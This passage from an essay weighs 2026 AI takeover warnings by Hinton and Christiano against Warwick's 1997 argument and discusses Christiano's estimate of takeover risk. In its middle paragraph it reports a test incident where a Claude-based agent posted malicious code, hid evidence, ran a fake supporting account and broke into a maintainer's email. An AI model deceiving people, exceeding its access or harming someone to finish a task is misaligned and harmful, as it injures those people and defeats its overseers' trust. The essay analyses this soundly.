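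Warwick had not been that definite about timing in his 1997 article. Yet Christiano had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026) lists the insurer Manulife and the telephone company TELUS among the sponsors. Companies like these do not usually sponsor events on subjects that people ridicule. In *'Sock puppets'*, Shivaune Field (2026) covered the lectures for Forbes Australia as a warning from two pioneers and did not question their seriousness.

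Hinton even used a version of Warwick's argument, saying there were few examples in nature of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones. The comparison is no stronger in 2026 than in 1997, but Hinton had helped create the technology he was warning about, and it now existed.

Christiano could also describe a real incident. Earlier in 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the person maintaining the code got in the way, the agent hid evidence, created a second account that posed as an ordinary user to support its request, and broke into the maintainer's email. The incident shows that an AI system can deceive people to complete a task, which was only a conjecture in Warwick's day, but it does not show that such systems could defeat an army or would try to.

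Christiano put the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. That estimate implies about a 90 percent chance that no takeover happens in that time. If none does, people who remember only the headline may still count the estimate as a false alarm, and it would be a recent one from inside the field.
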